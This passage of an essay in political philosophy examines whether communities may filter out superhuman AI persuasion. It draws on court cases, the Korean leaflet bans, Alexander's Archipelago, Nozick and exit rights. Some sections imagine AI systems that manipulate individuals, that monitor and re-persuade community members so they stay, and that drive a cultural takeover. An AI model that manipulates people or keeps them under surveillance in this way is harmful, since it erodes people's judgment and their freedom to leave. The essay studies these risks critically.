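The legal scholar Marko Milanovic (2023) argues that coercion takes two forms. One is extortion, which pressures a state's choices by threatening or inflicting harm. The other is control, which takes away the state's ability to make or carry out a choice, as when hackers alter the vote count in an election. Superhuman persuasion is not extortion, but it might be control if it left voters with no real capacity to decide otherwise. That would be very hard to argue for an AI that sways a few per cent of them.

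The UN General Assembly took a much broader view in its 1981 declaration against intervention and interference. One clause gives states a duty to refrain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" intended to interfere in another state's internal affairs. The declaration passed by 120 votes to 22, with most Western countries against, and is not binding. The clause doesn't require propaganda to be false or coercive, so a government could invoke it against an accurate report about its prisons if it thought the reporters were hostile. This is probably the worst of the rules on propaganda, though it is the one a closed community would most like a guarantor to adopt.

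In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, a remedy that didn't involve punishing a speaker. It acted after intelligence reports of a coordinated online campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu, and its reasons included undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. The country voted again in May 2025, although the authorities barred Georgescu from standing. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that courts should annul elections over campaign conduct only in exceptional cases, and not on classified intelligence alone. Holding a second vote makes sense if the effects of persuasion fade within months, but it doesn't help if the persuader can run the same campaign again.

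### Balloons over the Korean border

South Korea has been trying to decide for six years whether to treat sending leaflets into North Korea, a closed society, as a right or a danger. Activists, many of them defectors from the North, float balloons across the border with leaflets criticising Kim Jong Un, often with dollar bills and USB sticks of world news. In 2020, after threats from the North, South Korea's parliament made this punishable by up to three years in prison.

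The Constitutional Court struck the ban down in September 2023 by seven votes to two. The Korea Times' *Anti-leaflet law ruled unconstitutional* (2024) reports that the majority saw the ban as a restriction on the content of political speech, which only an unavoidable need can justify, and blamed the North Korean regime for any danger. Four of them added that it is wrong to punish leafleters for what others do in response, according to JoongAng Ilbo's *‘대북전단 살포 처벌’ 위헌…“표현의 자유 제한 지나쳐*. The two dissenters thought the law restricted only a method of delivery, and doubted that anything milder would keep residents near the border safe. The court was less willing to protect subversive messages circulating within South Korea than those sent out of it. On the same day, it upheld a separate law under which South Koreans can go to prison for praising an anti-government organisation.

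North Korea regards the leaflets as outright aggression. TRT World's *North Korea warns South with 'shower of shells' over anti-Pyongyang leaflets* quotes its state media calling them psychological warfare and a "preemptive attack". In 2024, the North replied with balloons full of rubbish, which started fires around Seoul. A Korean law article from that year, *오물풍선 이후 대북전단에 관한 헌법적 검토* (on leaflets after the "filth balloons"), argues that the court had protected the leaflets only because South Korean law treats the two Koreas as parts of one nation with a special relationship, and that the protection would end if that relationship collapsed. The article proposes banning launches that lack military permission and punishing people whose launches endanger others.

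The government has since found other ways to stop the balloons. OhmyNews' *통일부 "대북전단 중지 요청, 헌재 결정에 어긋나지 않아* reported that in June 2025 it was looking at laws on aviation, disaster zones and high-pressure gas. Aviation law now bans balloons of any weight from no-fly zones near the border, according to Kim's *바라만 보던 ‘접경지 대북전단 살포’…경찰 제지 근거 생겼다*. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *South Korea tightens drone and draft evasion laws* (2026). Police have also had an explicit power to block launches since 1 July 2026. A constitutional scholar Kim interviewed called this a roundabout way of re-enacting the annulled law.

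Herald Business' *Police to receive monthly North Korea threat assessments before intercepting leaflet launches* describes police guidelines under which a committee considers how North Korea has retaliated in the past and whether recent leaflets have reached its territory. Officers can then seize equipment or physically restrain the activists. More violent retaliation by the North therefore strengthens the case for stopping the leaflets.

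A guarantor should not copy Seoul in stopping messages because they risk retaliation. If that risk were reason enough, any community could silence its critics by threatening to shell them. India's public-order argument has the same weakness, because it would give the most protection from missionaries to the people most willing to riot over conversions. Seoul has an excuse, since it cannot control North Korea's army and has to protect people within its range, but a guarantor is supposed to be strong enough to restrain the community that retaliates.

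Korean law has also tried to draw the line at the speaker's nationality. The Korea Times' *Law banning foreigners' political activity ruled unconstitutional* (2026) describes the case of two Mongolian students who wanted to ask presidential candidates about discrimination against foreigners, but learned that a general ban on political activity by foreign residents prevented this. In November 2026, the Constitutional Court found the ban unconstitutional because it did not specify which activities it covered. The ban stays in force until parliament revises it, by the end of 2028 at the latest. The judges held that foreigners have a right to free expression, though not to vote, and mentioned that Germany allows foreigners' political activity in general and lists the exceptions. Germany's approach is a better model than a general ban for a framework in which nearly every recruiter is a foreigner.

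### War for preachers, and islands without visitors

In lectures at Salamanca in 1539, the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that obstructing missionaries could justify war. He rejected most of the usual excuses for Spain's conquests in the Americas, including the claim that the inhabitants' refusal to become Christians justified war, but he thought Christians had a right to preach there. If the inhabitants or their rulers obstructed the preachers, the Spaniards should first reason with them, could then preach anyway, and could fight if they had no other way to make preaching safe. He added that such a war might hinder conversions more than help them, and that it would then be wrong to wage it.

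On this view, a community that shuts out missionaries commits the aggression. Vitoria's reasoning has a gap, since sixteenth-century Spain would not have let Muslims preach in Seville on the same terms. He reserved the right to preach for the true religion, and no guarantor could enforce such a right for everybody without first settling which religion that was. A weaker version of his argument survives. If people have a right to hear about other ways of life, a ruler who blocks every message wrongs them, and the guarantor might have to act on their behalf.

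By contrast, policies on isolated peoples generally aim to prevent contact. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants attack most visitors and killed the American missionary John Allen Chau in 2018. In 1987 Brazil gave up its policy of seeking out isolated groups, and it now generally leaves them alone unless their survival is at risk. In a judgment published in 2025 on the Tagaeri and Taromenane peoples of Ecuador, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states must protect such peoples' territory and respect their decision to remain isolated.

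The main reason for barring contact with isolated peoples is disease. They have little immunity to common infections, and first contact has repeatedly killed a large part of a group within a few years. A missionary with influenza endangers them whatever he preaches, so this reason is not really a precedent for restricting persuasion. The second reason, that people who hide from outsiders or shoot arrows at them have made their wishes clear, is closer to a precedent. But outsiders cannot ask each individual, so a young islander who would love to see a city has no way to tell them.

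A community that has never met a superhuman persuader resembles one with no immunity to measles in one respect. A persuader who could persuade nearly anyone would do damage on first contact, before a court had time to examine what it said. But the comparison is also misleading, because people can be persuaded for good reasons and infection has nothing to do with reasons.

### Rules for a persuader nobody can match

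Most of these rules would still catch somebody if the persuader were superhuman, but often not the persuader.

| What the rule depends on | Precedents | Against a superhuman persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Force or threats | Every system above | Still sound, but it would not need them |
| Known falsehood | 1936 convention; fraud laws | Catches liars, but it could keep to the truth |
| Inducements | Greek and Indian statutes | Mainly stops ordinary competition for members |
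| The listener's weakness | Greece, France | Covers every listener |
| The listener's dependence | *Larissis* | Works unless people no longer want to break off |
| Coercion of a state | *Nicaragua* | Probably misses it |
| Place or channel | Balloon bans, no-contact zones | Works, at a high cost to willing listeners |

The rule about weakness changes the most when the persuader outclasses everybody. Judges applying it in Kokkinakis had to guess how intelligent a cantor's wife was, and Martens was right to find this absurd. With such a persuader they would not have to guess, because every listener is inexperienced by comparison. But the rule would then cover an AI doctor's good advice as well as the recruiter's appeals. The French requirement of serious harm would exempt the doctor, but the guarantor would then have to judge which ways of life are harmful.

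The test in *Larissis* works better because a guarantor could apply it without assessing the doctrine, the arguments or the listener's intellect. The guarantor would ask who started the conversation, whether the listener could end it, and whether the recruiter controlled anything the listener needed. It could forbid an AI that runs a village's clinic to recruit the patients, and require every recruiter to stop when told to. These rules would do a lot of good against today's AI, since most people avoid its influence by not replying.

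The court accepted that Zounara was free because she left, but this test would fail against near-irresistible persuasion, since a sufficiently able recruiter could make sure that nobody wanted to leave. The guarantor could instead look at how many people leave. If 1,000 people start talking to a recruiter and 900 break off, the freedom to leave is probably real. If only three do, something may well be wrong, although a very good recruiter with a very good offer might produce the same figures. This evidence would also arrive late, after most of the 1,000 had moved.

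Only rules about place and channel would work however skilled the persuader is, because they stop the message before anyone hears it. A ban on sending leaflets by balloon works as well against persuasive leaflets as against weak ones, but it also keeps out leaflets that readers would have been grateful for. The rulers keenest to impose such a ban are often those whose subjects have the most to learn from outside.

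## A community's claim to keep outside messages out

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Scott Alexander lets each community decide which outside messages to allow in and how much informational contact to have with other communities. Nobody may force more contact on it. UniGov keeps out unwanted messages, which Alexander describes as "memetic contamination". Memes are ideas and habits that spread as people copy one another. For example, no other community may broadcast media that objectify women at a community that wants to avoid them, and nobody may import televisions into a community that wants to live without modern technology.

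Alexander's reason is that surroundings change what people choose even when nobody forces them. Besides tobacco billboards, he gives the example of being on a diet while colleagues kept leaving open boxes of donuts in the doctors' lounge, knowing he would take at least one. He could have asked them to stop, but they probably wouldn't have, and he would have come across another box elsewhere. He concludes only that telling people they are free to refuse doesn't solve the problem, not that bringing in donuts is wrong.

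This rule avoids much of the trouble that courts have had with missionaries. UniGov only has to know whether the community has refused a broadcast, not whether the broadcast is false, manipulative or harmful, or how clever the audience is. But a refusal made for a bad reason counts just as much as any other. A ruler who wants to keep his subjects from learning about famine or plenty abroad can invoke the rule as easily as a village that wants quiet evenings.

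Alexander's ban on importing televisions also protects the community from contact that some of its own residents want. A broadcast can reach unwilling listeners, but there is little point in shipping a television to an island unless somebody there wants one. Alexander does not discuss what that resident is owed.

### What outsiders and the guarantor owe a closed community

A defender of the rule might be making any of three claims:

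- A community may restrict what its own members read, watch and pass on.
- Outsiders must not send a community what it has refused.
- The guarantor must stop outsiders who send it anyway.

Nozick accepts the first claim, since he lets people agree by contract to limits on which books may circulate. He also argues that if the members of a small community jointly own its land, they may decide together what happens there, whereas the citizens of a nation don't own its land in this way.

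Neither argument does much to bind outsiders. A monastery may forbid its monks to read newspapers, and a monk who has vowed to obey has little ground to complain when the abbot confiscates one. But the newspaper's editor took no vow and doesn't wrong the monks by mailing them a copy. Because the monastery owns its land, it may turn away the delivery van, and the guarantor may help if the driver breaks in. A radio signal, or an article that a monk looks up on a phone, doesn't trespass as the driver does. Kukathas's imagined society treats broadcasts this way too.

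Even if outsiders ought to respect a refusal, it doesn't follow that anyone should force them to. For example, it would be unkind to keep sending party invitations to a family in mourning, but most people would not call the police about it.

The best argument for enforcement is that a community may be too weak to protect itself. A village could jam a radio station, but it might have no way to stop an AI that can reach every resident through many channels. Its right to refuse messages would then do little unless somebody stronger enforced it. The guarantor enforces the right of exit for the same reason. The case for enforcement therefore depends on how well filters work. A village that can buy a good filter cheaply needs no help, but if no filter works, the guarantor would have to inspect what everybody sends to everybody else.

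That would be a lot of power to give a body that Alexander barely describes. One pseudonymous critic of the Archipelago asks who would serve in UniGov's military, who would control it, and what say the islanders would have in a government that taxes them. The critic also asks who would write the curriculum for the class that UniGov requires every child to take. Alexander's defenders reply that he meant the islands as a model for judging small changes, not as a constitution. That is a reasonable defence of the essay, but anyone who wants a real body to enforce the contamination rule still has to answer these questions.

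Nozick considers a harsher version of the case for silencing outsiders. Some people think humanity is now too corrupt to choose a good way of life voluntarily, so somebody must silence those who lead others back to bad habits. He replies that people who hold this view are so obviously fallible that few others will trust them with the power to stamp out ideas. He also agrees with Tocqueville that people develop good judgment only by being free. A village majority is fallible too, but its mistakes do less damage because they affect only one village.

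### Nine hundred residents against one hundred

Suppose a village of 1,000 adults votes 900 to 100 to close its border to outside media. Under Alexander's rule, this counts as the community's decision, so UniGov would stop anyone who sent films or letters to the 100 who voted against it. The rule doesn't require a vote, because Alexander allows a community's charter to establish an absolute monarch, who would presumably decide for everyone.

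The majority's position is strongest if all 1,000 people signed a charter that let a majority restrict the media. In that case, the dissenters agreed to the procedure, even if they didn't agree to this use of it. The position is much weaker if the charter never mentioned media, or if some of the 100 were born in the village and signed nothing. Nozick would even let people sell themselves into slavery, but he adds that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another." If a whole generation contracted out of the framework, he says, it would apply again when the next generation came of age.

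The 900 might reply that the dissenters had a vote like everyone else. Nozick argues against treating a vote as consent in his well-known Tale of the Slave. You begin at the mercy of a brutal master, who gradually becomes kinder. He lets you work in the city, as long as you send him three-sevenths of your wages and avoid activities that might threaten his income, such as mountain climbing. Then he hands his power to his 10,000 other slaves, who decide by vote what you may do. They let you speak in their discussions, later agree to count your ballot if they are tied, and finally add your vote to theirs. Nozick asks which of these steps ended your slavery, and it is hard to find one.

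By the same reasoning, the 900 do not gain the right to decide what the 100 dissenters may read merely by counting their votes. Unlike the slave, however, the villagers can leave, which is an important advantage. The 100 could move to an open village or found one.

How much this helps depends on whether people would go. Alexander himself doubts that many would. Americans can move to Canada fairly easily, or drive to another state with different laws, but very few do so for political reasons, because their property, friends, families and jobs keep them where they are. He also admits that the real world has no empty islands where people could start again. The pseudonymous critic predicts the opposite problem, that people would leave at the first conflict until many islands held only one or two residents. The American experience supports Alexander, though more people might move if UniGov paid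 the fare. Most of the 100 would probably stay and put up with the ban, which the 900 should not take as agreement.

The majority could also try to get its way without force, by refusing to trade with or befriend anyone who keeps an outside connection. Nozick thinks such a boycott can be legitimate, because each person still has a choice. He expects boycotts to fail in a large society, where many people could profit by breaking them. In a village of 1,000, a boycott might well succeed and make life about as hard for the dissenters as a legal ban would. But the dissenters could keep their connection if they were willing to accept that hardship, and the guarantor would not be helping to take it away.

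### Filters for territories, households and people

The village could instead let each household or each person choose what to block. Suppose 40 of the 100 dissenters live in households where everyone wants outside media, while the other 60 live with someone who voted to close the border. Under the household filter, any adult can block outside media for the whole home.

| Filter covers | Who decides | Dissenters who can receive outside media | How outside ideas still reach the 900 |
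|---|---|---|---|
| The territory | The village majority | 0 of 100 | Hardly at all, if the filter works |
| Each household | Any adult there who wants it closed | 40 of 100 | Through neighbours |
| Each person | That person | 100 of 100 | Through neighbours and family |

Household filters make sense for parents who want to control what young children see. Among adults, they repeat the problem of the village vote on a smaller scale, because a husband can block what his wife reads. If the rule let any adult lift the household's filter, some of the 900 would have to live with outside films playing in the kitchen.

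Personal filters let every adult refuse messages without deciding for anyone else. The main objection is that they don't give the 900 the kind of village they want. If each of them regularly talks with 20 other villagers, chosen at random, the chance that none of the 20 is a dissenter is about

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

So about 88% of the majority would regularly talk to someone who receives outside media. Alexander had a similar problem with the donuts, because his resolve to refuse them didn't stop his colleagues from bringing them in.

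But the AI loses much of its persuasive advantage when its ideas arrive through a neighbour. Neighbours talk at human speed, and limiting the AI to that speed helped to erase its lead over elite debaters. People can also interrupt a neighbour. The protection is far from complete, because people may trust a neighbour more than a machine, and a clever recruiter could coach the dissenters on what to tell their friends. Still, if the 900 object even to hearing their neighbours' opinions, their complaint is no longer mainly about superhuman persuasion.

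For these reasons, the right that the guarantor enforces should probably belong to individuals. If a recruiter keeps writing after you have told it to stop, it is overriding your decision, and the guarantor can intervene without depriving any willing listener. If the village refuses messages that 100 residents want, a guarantor that enforced the refusal would be helping one group of residents control another. The village could still run a territorial filter under its own charter and at its own expense. If all 1,000 residents refuse outside media, the guarantor can enforce every refusal, which in effect closes the border to those media until a resident changes their mind.

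Alexander's practical advice also supports smaller filters. Since no real archipelago is available, he suggests encouraging society to divide into subcultures, many of them online. He notes that what he sees in the media already depends more on the moderation policies of a few websites, and on whom he blocks on Facebook, than on censorship laws. Meaningness' *Archipelago politics* calls his essay brilliant but argues that neither subcultures nor the Archipelago, their natural political expression, can work. If that is right, Alexander's fallback fails along with his utopia. Personal filters might survive this objection, because they only have to stop unwanted messages, not hold a community together.

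### Enclaves that could last indefinitely

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris expects much stronger filters, and fears that many people will choose to live behind them. To isolate this problem, he assumes that neither AI nor a small group of humans seizes power, and that society shares wealth widely enough that nobody has to work. He also assumes that no central authority decides how far AIs should help people shield their beliefs. His scenario is therefore roughly what might happen if a guarantor left filtering entirely to families and communities.

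Shlegeris argues that the outside world will become more dangerous. AI will be able to try out provocative new ideas and entertainments far faster than human writers can. Once AI labour is cheap enough, almost everybody will also be worth manipulating. At present, skilled people study the very rich to work out how to get money from them, but it isn't worth their time to do this to a schoolteacher. He imagines that anyone who flirts with you might be following a plan that took an AI the equivalent of years to prepare.

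AI will make isolation easier. Today, parents who want to protect their children from mainstream culture have to review every book and website, find other textbooks, and often settle for worse ones. An AI could write them 10,000 gripping novels that share their values, or teach excellent mathematics without ever mentioning evolution. It could read every message a child receives. Children from closed communities also tend to struggle later because they lack the qualifications and contacts employers want, but this disadvantage disappears if nobody needs a job.

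He gives the example of a pastor who asks an AI what it will do to his congregation. The AI tells him that the members will become more faithful if they use AI deliberately to defend their faith, and will lose their faith if they don't. The pastor asks for advice and gets a plan of content filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. If medicine also stops people from dying of old age, the elders who adopt such a plan in 2025 could still be in charge in 3025, so the community would not even change through one generation replacing another.

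Some of Shlegeris's friends expect people to give up such arrangements once they think carefully about their beliefs. He thinks these friends mistake the habits of a few truth-seekers for human nature. He expects a devout Christian to switch to another AI if the first one tells them that the evidence is against Christianity.

Shlegeris is not confident in this forecast, and parts of it go well beyond the current evidence. AI persuaders are not yet so dangerous that people need to hide from them, since most voters texted by campaigns in 2026 didn't reply. The claim about permanence also depends on very tight filters or very long lives. If a community's members had just enough children to replace themselves and it kept 95% of each generation, it would shrink to 13% of its original size over 40 generations, or about 1,000 years. If it kept 99%, it would shrink to 67%, and large families could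 make up for that loss.

*AGI and Lock-in* independently argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values far into the future. But even a perfect record of a community's beliefs would not ensure that anyone still held them.

One reader objected that people will sooner or later talk to an honest AI that cares about them, out of curiosity or by accident, and that it will gradually talk them out of the enclave. Shlegeris replied that an honest chatbot is structurally no different from one trying to take all your money, and that it would be reasonable to have your own AI supervise your conversations, or your children's, with either. This is a good reply, because a family that wants to block fraud will buy much the same filter as one that wants to keep out the findings of geology.

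Another objection is that AI companies' published rules for their models would prevent an AI from keeping people ignorant. Shlegeris doubts that companies should decide how much exposure to outside views their customers need, and expects people to pay for models that support their beliefs unless somebody bans such models. A guarantor could impose that ban, but it would then decide what every religious school may teach.

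### Persuasion by the home community

A filter at the border does not stop persuasion from inside the community. The pastor's AI can read what members write, notice when somebody begins to doubt, and speak to them that evening. It has much better access than an outside recruiter, who has to find people willing to reply. Residents may also have known it since childhood and depend on it for lessons, medical advice or company. That would give it the kind of power over them that worried the European court in the air force case.

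It can also repeat itself. Suppose that every conversation shifts opinion by 10 points, that 40% of the shift survives each month (roughly the first month's figure in the *Science* follow-up), and that the effects of separate conversations add up:

| Persuader | Just after a conversation | Just before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Outside AI, one conversation | 10 points, falling to 1.6 after two months | None follows |
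| Home AI, every month for years | 16.7 points | 6.7 points |

Nobody has shown that effects add up this neatly, and people may stop listening to an AI that lectures them every month. But the calculation does explain why fading effects are less of an obstacle for the community you already belong to. Your community only has to keep renewing your wish to stay, while an outside recruiter has to get you to move before the effect wears off.

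This comes close to the engineered wants that Nozick excluded from his model. In practice, a closed border would give the community's AI a monopoly on persuasion. The village complained about outside recruiters partly because nobody in the village could answer them, but with its filter in place, nobody could answer the village's own AI either.

A personal right to filter should therefore cover the village's own AI as well as foreign ones. Residents should be able to stop either from trying to persuade them without losing access to the clinic or the school. A community could accept this fairly easily if it wants to protect its members' judgment, but would resist it if it mainly wants to keep its membership up.

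### Takeover, enclosure and the symmetry problem

If outside persuasion can dissolve a community and filters can imprison its members, a world of many communities needs to avoid both. Ramsahoye models this with two variables, adapting an essay by the economist Robin Hanson about the "garden", "wall" and "world" of a utopia. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its way of life as newcomers arrive and children grow up. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross between communities. Taking each variable at its extremes gives four outcomes:

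| | Low permeability | High permeability |
|---|---|---|
| **High integrity** | Meta-dystopian enclosure: every community is sealed, and its values stay fixed | Meta-utopian uplift: distinct communities last, while people move and learn from one another |
| **Low integrity** | Cultural collapse: communities lose their identity, and no outside influence arrives to revive them | Monocultural takeover: one culture spreads until the others have gone |

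Ramsahoye places a "clash of civilisations", in which many cultures compete for survival and supremacy, between these extremes. Ramsahoye thinks AI could push the world from this clash towards uplift, takeover or enclosure.

A set of ideas can take over without an aggressor. A state that wins the race to build powerful AI might impose its culture with personalised propaganda, but an especially catchy set of ideas could also spread everywhere without anyone intending it. Everyone might even voluntarily adopt the same attractive utopia, and whatever was valuable in the other utopias would still be lost. A guarantor that looks only for wrongdoers would miss the last two cases.

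People can be comfortable in an enclosed community. Ramsahoye imagines a world where every community is good and everyone lives in the one they want, but calls it only moderately good if nobody can ever move. People may change their minds, and communities that never meet have little chance to correct one another's moral mistakes. In the most extreme version of enclosure, a state uses AI to design members whose values already fit the community, so they never want to leave.

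Ramsahoye's model has a weakness when applied to Alexander's rule, because permeability combines the movement of people with the movement of ideas, which Archipelago treats separately. A village in Archipelago may refuse every foreign film, while UniGov flies out anyone who asks to go. This village has no clear position on Ramsahoye's diagram because it is closed to ideas but open to people leaving. Combining the two makes some sense, since people who hear nothing from outside will rarely ask to leave, but a guarantor can still protect one kind of openness without the other.

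Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of Ramsahoye's article, calls the central difficulty the symmetry problem. The obvious defences against takeover are to close borders, filter information and control what members see, but these also trap members, suppress dissent and stop a community from learning that it is wrong about something. Removing them brings back the danger of takeover. A central authority could impose the filters on everyone, but they could also spread without one, as communities find they need ever stronger defences to survive.

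Aggarwal thinks that a safe region between the two disasters, if there is one, depends on whether defences can be selective rather than total. He treats this as an open empirical question about whether attack or defence will have the advantage. Part of the answer depends on how strong the persuaders are. Suppose that you receive 100 manipulative messages a year and your filter catches 95% of them, while letting through most honest ones. If each message that gets past it has a 1% chance of winning you over, your risk for the year is

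1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.01)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If a single message is enough to capture you, and 100 such messages arrive each year, a filter that catches 95% of them leaves a yearly risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Even a filter that caught 99.9% would leave a risk of nearly 10% a year, and it would probably have to block many honest messages too. A selective filter is therefore a sensible defence against persuaders who usually fail, but a poor one against nearly irresistible persuasion. Today's AI persuaders usually fail to change anything that people care about deeply, so a village that sealed its border against them would give up much contact for fairly little protection.

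## Why leaving freely requires knowing the alternatives

A village that seals its border completely may also make its residents' right to leave useless. The argument for this is short:

1. The framework tolerates communities with harsh or strange rules because their members can leave.
2. Nobody can choose to leave for a place they have never heard of.
3. People who grow up behind a complete inbound filter never hear of any other place.
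4. They therefore cannot use their right of exit, and their community loses its excuse for its rules.

Nozick treats keeping a community's members ignorant as a threat to freedom of movement, separate from the ordinary difficulty of finding out about other places. That seems right, because people on a remote island who hear little news are merely unlucky, but villagers have a complaint against elders who burn their mail.

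People do run away from homes they hate without knowing where they will end up, but they usually have to be desperate first. Suppose you rate life in each community out of 100, and moving is enough trouble that you would leave only once home fell more than 10 points below what you expect elsewhere. If you know of a community you would rate at 70, you leave when home falls below 60. If you know nothing about the outside and guess that life there rates 20, you stay until home falls below 10. When members don't know the alternatives, the elders can therefore make life much worse before anyone leaves.

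### Whether a bare right to leave is enough

Kukathas would reject the argument, since by his standard even Fatima, the village wife who doesn't know she could leave, is free to do so. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes him as calling exit "the individual's only fundamental right". Kukathas also holds that people's preferences, and how they came to have them, don't affect whether they are free. Many cultures don't value personal autonomy, and he thinks a liberal state should tolerate them rather than try to reform them. He does say that a substantive freedom to leave depends on a wider society that is open to those who go.

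The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin replied in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a formal right of this kind is not enough. She agreed that the right to leave must override any right of the group, but argued that girls and women often lack the capacities needed to use it, so they don't hold it on equal terms with men. A girl whose family has taught her since birth to obey may not think she is entitled to a different life. Okin had already criticised Kukathas's view that the state should annul a forced marriage if the bride appeals for help, because her family can make such an appeal extremely difficult in many ways.

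Fagan supports Okin's side with research by Sawitri Saharso on Hindu women in the Netherlands whose husbands abused them. Dutch law let them divorce, but their religious community forbade divorce and remarriage, returning to their parents' families would disgrace those families, and they risked banishment. One woman described her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body", but said the honour it demanded of her was false. Fagan concludes that some people can't leave without coming to see themselves as a different person.

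These women lived in an open society, so ignorance of other ways of life was probably not their main obstacle. Their situation suggests that knowing the alternatives, even if necessary, is not enough to make a right of exit usable. But if free exit also required self-confidence and an identity that could survive the move, whoever guarantees the right would have to supervise how every community raises its children, which Kukathas has good reason to resist.

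Supplying information is much less intrusive, and even Kukathas would find one argument for it hard to dismiss. Suppose the door of Fatima's house is unlocked, but the elders tell her it is locked. Nobody would stop her from walking out, yet the elders are keeping her there by deceit, and even Nozick's minimal state protects people against fraud. If the elders say nothing about the door, they commit no fraud. But suppose the guarantor, whose job is to keep the door unlocked, puts up a sign saying that it is, and the elders take the sign down. A filter that blocks all news of the right to leave does the same thing as removing the sign.

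A guarantor that enforced such a filter would share the blame. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that scholars have wrongly treated intervening in minority groups and relying on members' ability to leave as the only options, because they overlook the state's own role in making some members vulnerable. In Archipelago, UniGov would play that role whenever it blocked a letter that might have told Fatima she could leave.

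### Help for people who leave

*Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath, 2010) agrees with Okin that a right to leave is often of little use on its own, but proposes a different remedy. One example is Franky, a young man who left the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect, after he stopped believing its leader's teachings. Leaving was easier for him than building a life afterwards. He lost most contact with his family, had no training or connections, and fell into substance abuse.

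Ben-Porath therefore wants the wider society to provide what the article calls entrance paths, including adult education, job training, support for organisations of former members, and laws that let runaway teenagers work and get medical care without a guardian. The wider society should pay for these because it gains a member when the community loses one. The same approach leads Ben-Porath to oppose using schools to teach children that they might leave their culture. Orthodox Jewish girls taught this might become unmarriageable in their community, and many parents would avoid the lessons by switching to private schools or home schooling.

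For a modern democracy, this is a sensible division of labour. But Franky must have known about the nearby town where he went looking for a new life. Ben-Porath's proposals serve adults who already want to leave, and in America such adults can hardly avoid learning that other ways of life exist. In a community with a complete filter on outside information, few people would come to want to leave, and those who did would not know that help was available.

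### What children need to know

Children are the hardest case because they never chose their community and depend on it for nearly everything they know. Nozick wants someone to tell them about the alternatives, but he has no answer for parents who think it important to keep their children from learning about "a community of great sexual freedom" a hundred miles away.

He rules out "compulsory information programs" for adults entering new communities as paternalistic. The two positions are consistent if adults can compare communities before joining one, while children born into a community could not. But a young woman who reaches adulthood without having heard of any other community is in the same position as a child, and it would be odd for the guarantor's duty to inform her to end when she becomes an adult.

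American courts have faced a milder version of the dispute. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16, but Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, members of Amish churches, withdrew theirs after the eighth grade, at about 14. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* presents the case as a conflict between the state's power to compel schooling and the parents' right to educate their children in line with their religion. The US Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1972, finding, according to LegalFly's *Wisconsin v Yoder*, that the state had no interest compelling enough to justify the burden on their religion. Justice Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should have considered the children's own wishes separately.

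Children's answers about whether they want to stay in school are limited by what they know, even though asking them seems fair. A 14-year-old who has lived only among the Amish can sincerely say that she wants no more school, but her answer is weak evidence of what she would want after two years at a high school. Sending her there first would do what her parents went to court to prevent.

The ruling is also a poor precedent for a complete filter, because Amish children had eight years of schooling and lived among other Americans, so they knew other ways of life existed. The last two years of required schooling mattered more for preparing them to live differently. Ben-Porath suggests that Wisconsin could have accepted the exemption and set up a fund to educate adults who had left school early, including Amish who later struggled to find work. This would have respected the parents' decision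 while making it easier for their children to revise it.

Natural Rights Libertarian's blog post *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* opposes any compulsory curriculum. It argues that communities must trade to survive, so their children will pick up useful skills and news of the wider world anyway. It adds that children whose education is still neglected could, once grown, sue their parents or the community's leaders for damages.

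A right to sue might deter some neglect, but people can sue over what they missed only if they find out they missed it, so the communities that filter information most thoroughly would face the fewest lawsuits. The argument from trade is reasonable for a poor farming community today, but it fails in the future Shlegeris describes, where AI provides for everyone and an enclave doesn't need to deal with outsiders.

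### UniGov's class

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, Alexander imagines a couple who help found a conservative Christian colony and then have a daughter who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Alexander thinks a free ticket out is not nearly enough for children, who may not know they can escape, or may believe they are evil or would be betraying their families by leaving. He therefore adds strict laws on child-rearing and the compulsory class about the other islands, taught by a UniGov representative. The class also gives children "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and tells them where to find the nearest UniGov representative if they want to leave.

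The class is, in an obvious sense, persuasion across a border. A representative of the only army in the Archipelago comes into the village and talks to children who are not allowed to walk out. The Greek airmen found it hard to break off a conversation with their officers, and schoolchildren are in a weaker position than airmen. If a neighbouring community sent such a teacher, UniGov would have to turn the teacher back.

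UniGov's best defence is that telling people about their rights is different from recruiting them. Police officers who tell a suspect about the right to a lawyer are not recruiting clients for lawyers. This defence works for the directions to the representative and for a plain statement that other communities exist. It doesn't work for the "non-brainwashed" view of the world, because somebody has to decide which of a village's beliefs count as brainwashing, and the villagers founded their colony to get away from people who would decide that for them.

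It also works badly for the list of communities Alexander describes. The list always begins with UniGov's capital, which UniGov considers "an inoffensive, neutral option" for people with nowhere particular in mind. The Christian parents might well find a city that admits everybody more offensive than most of the alternatives. UniGov also gains residents there, so it competes with the communities whose children it teaches.

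But if UniGov drops the lesson about the world, it will fail some of the children who most need help. Directions to an office are little help to a girl who believes that the air outside is poisonous or that UniGov jails runaways. UniGov could reasonably correct false claims about leaving, because it can check them and they interfere with a right it must enforce. It could not correct a belief that people who leave go to hell without taking sides on religion, and that belief may do more to stop a child from leaving than any lie about the air.

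### A minimum notice of alternatives

A fair notice of alternatives would therefore contain much less than Alexander's class. It needs to tell people four things:

- Other communities exist, and you may move to any that will admit you.
- Each has its own requirements for joining, staying and leaving.
- There is a way to reach them, and somebody will pay if you can't.
- Certain people will help you before and after you go, and will not report you to your community.

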